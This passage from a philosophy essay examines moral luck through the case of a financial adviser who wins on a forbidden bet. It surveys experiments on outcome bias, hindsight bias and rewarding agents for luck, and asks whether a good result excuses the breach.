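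Fees are more complicated. Suppose each contract gives the adviser 10 percent of anything above $600,000, so Wendy claims $10,000 and Larry gets nothing. Those who think luck affects only what people owe afterward might count her fee as another debt that depends on luck. But the client agreed to pay for gains on permitted investments, and this wasn't one. Paying her would also encourage forbidden bets, because an adviser who earned $10,000 when one won and paid nothing when it lost would make $9,000 per bet on average.

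If Larry should refund a flat annual fee because he didn't do the job he was hired to do, Wendy should refund hers for the same reason. On Hurd and Moore's view, she has a better case for keeping it, because her client got more than the safe plan would have provided. But the client might reply that they had paid for an adviser who would follow instructions.

### Judging decisions by their results

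People's reactions to Wendy may be a poor guide to whether she wronged her client, because people tend to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988) report five experiments on it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would probably help him live longer but killed 8 percent of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 higher after a good result. When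 the experimenters asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also rated decisions higher after good results.

Another experiment is closer to the saver's case because it involved letting someone else choose. The experimenters asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing twice between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. Each time, both would win $20 if the card was red and nothing if it was black. One deck was half red and half black, and the mix in the other was unknown. The students then said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices, and how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to allow it.

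In one version, the classmate picked the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is mostly black, but not after a red one. So the classmate who lost had chosen better than the one who won. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three students became more willing and 12 became less willing. A client who gives Wendy more money to manage after her win may be making the same mistake.

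In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, after registering their plans. Each participant read only one version of the heart operation. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The new design may explain part of the increase, because many of the original students remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. Among participants who said that results shouldn't count, the effect was still 0.64. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the study's only replication and counts it as successful.

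### Paying agents for their luck

These were judgments about imaginary decisions. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, tested whether people also reward and punish agents for luck when real money is at stake. In their main experiment, with 304 participants, an agent chose either a lottery or a certain payment for a principal. Everyone then watched a four-sided die being rolled to decide the lottery, even if the agent had turned it down. The principal could give up to $15 of the experimenters' money to the agent and another randomly chosen agent, but couldn't keep any of it.

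Principals gave their agents less when the other option would have paid more, even if the agent had chosen the certain payment and the die had no effect on what the principal received. In six of the seven rounds with enough data to test this, principals gave significantly less to agents who had chosen the certain payment if the lottery won. Principals could see that nobody controlled the die, and they didn't take money away from agents overall, since they could give it to the other agent.

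Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people carry the useful habit of judging by results into a setting where it doesn't belong. Employers often can't see how carefully someone has worked, so they encourage effort by paying more for good results, which sometimes punishes people who did everything right. *Why Blame?*, a University of Melbourne summary of the research, calls it a "dismal lesson" that we may sometimes need to hold people responsible for what they can't control. But that need is a poor argument for going easy on Wendy, because her client knows what she did and wants to discourage forbidden bets, including the 90 percent that win.

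Later experiments more closely resembled the relationship between client and adviser. In Tilburg, 67 pairs of students played an investment game in which agents divided 100 points between a safe asset and a risky one. All the principals could see how much their agent had risked. Those who knew how the risky asset had turned out gave their agents an average of 28.8 points after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Those who had to decide on the reward before learning the result gave about 19 either way.

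In an experiment with 324 participants in Heidelberg, principals first asked for one of five strategies, ranging from very conservative to aggressive growth. After learning how much their agents had risked and whether it had paid off, they rated their satisfaction with the agent's decision on a scale where zero was neutral. Agents who had ignored the request and won got an average of 1.1, while those who had followed it and lost got 0.6. Agents who had ignored the request and lost got −0.2.

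This is very close to preferring Wendy to an obedient adviser who had bad luck. But the stakes were only €10, and an agent could ignore the request by risking too much or too little. The principals were also reporting how satisfied they were, and people can be satisfied with an agent who has wronged them.

### Comparing the lucky and the unlucky

In real life, people usually hear about one outcome at a time. Kneer and Machery tested what happens when people consider two together. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filled bath while she answers the phone for five minutes. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him standing where she left him.

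When 196 participants each read only one version, they rated the unlucky mother's action 0.44 standard deviations more wrong and the punishment she deserved 0.79 standard deviations higher. But when another 95 participants read both versions, 89 percent judged the two actions equally wrong and 87 percent judged the two mothers equally blameworthy. Only 64 percent thought they deserved the same punishment. A second story, about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead, produced similar results with 320 participants. 89 percent judged the lucky and unlucky toymakers' actions equally wrong, but only 55 percent gave them the same punishment.

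Kneer and Machery also looked for the cause of the difference. Among 566 people who read a single version of the bath story, those who knew the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at an average of 59 percent, and the others put it at 47 percent. Those who knew were also more likely to say the mother should have realized how dangerous it was. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along. Kneer and Skoczen (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found the same pattern in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. Harmful results made people think the harm had been more probable, and therefore judge the agent more negligent and culpable.

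Kneer and Machery find that most people, once they think about it, don't believe that outcomes affect wrongness or blame. This weakens the case for thinking that Larry acted worse than Wendy, because that case relies heavily on the feeling that he did. Kneer and Machery also conclude that there may be no puzzle of moral luck about wrongness or blame. That conclusion is too quick, because philosophers can still ask whether most people are right, and someone who says in a survey that outcomes don't matter may still resent unlucky drivers more than lucky ones.

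### Whether a good result excuses

The experiments give us a reason to distrust the thought that Wendy's win excuses her. People who hear only about the win are likely to overestimate how safe the bet was and how well she chose. Many would reject this reasoning if someone pointed it out. The bias also applies to losses, so Larry's client may be too quick to infer that Larry was exceptionally careless.

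The findings are less clear about whether Wendy wronged her client. Participants judged decisions, agents and deserved punishments, but nobody asked them whether a particular person had a complaint. Someone could consistently think that the two mothers acted equally wrongly and that only one of the boys was a victim. In both of Kneer and Machery's stories, the lucky result was also only that nothing bad happened, while Wendy's client gained $100,000. It would be more informative to describe both advisers to the same people and ask which of the clients deserves an apology.

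Even if nearly everyone answered "both," defenders of the simple view could still argue that rights protect interests and that the bet set back none of the client's interests, since that argument doesn't depend on how people feel about lucky advisers. But they shouldn't count the client's delight, or anyone else's feeling that the win makes everything all right, as further evidence.
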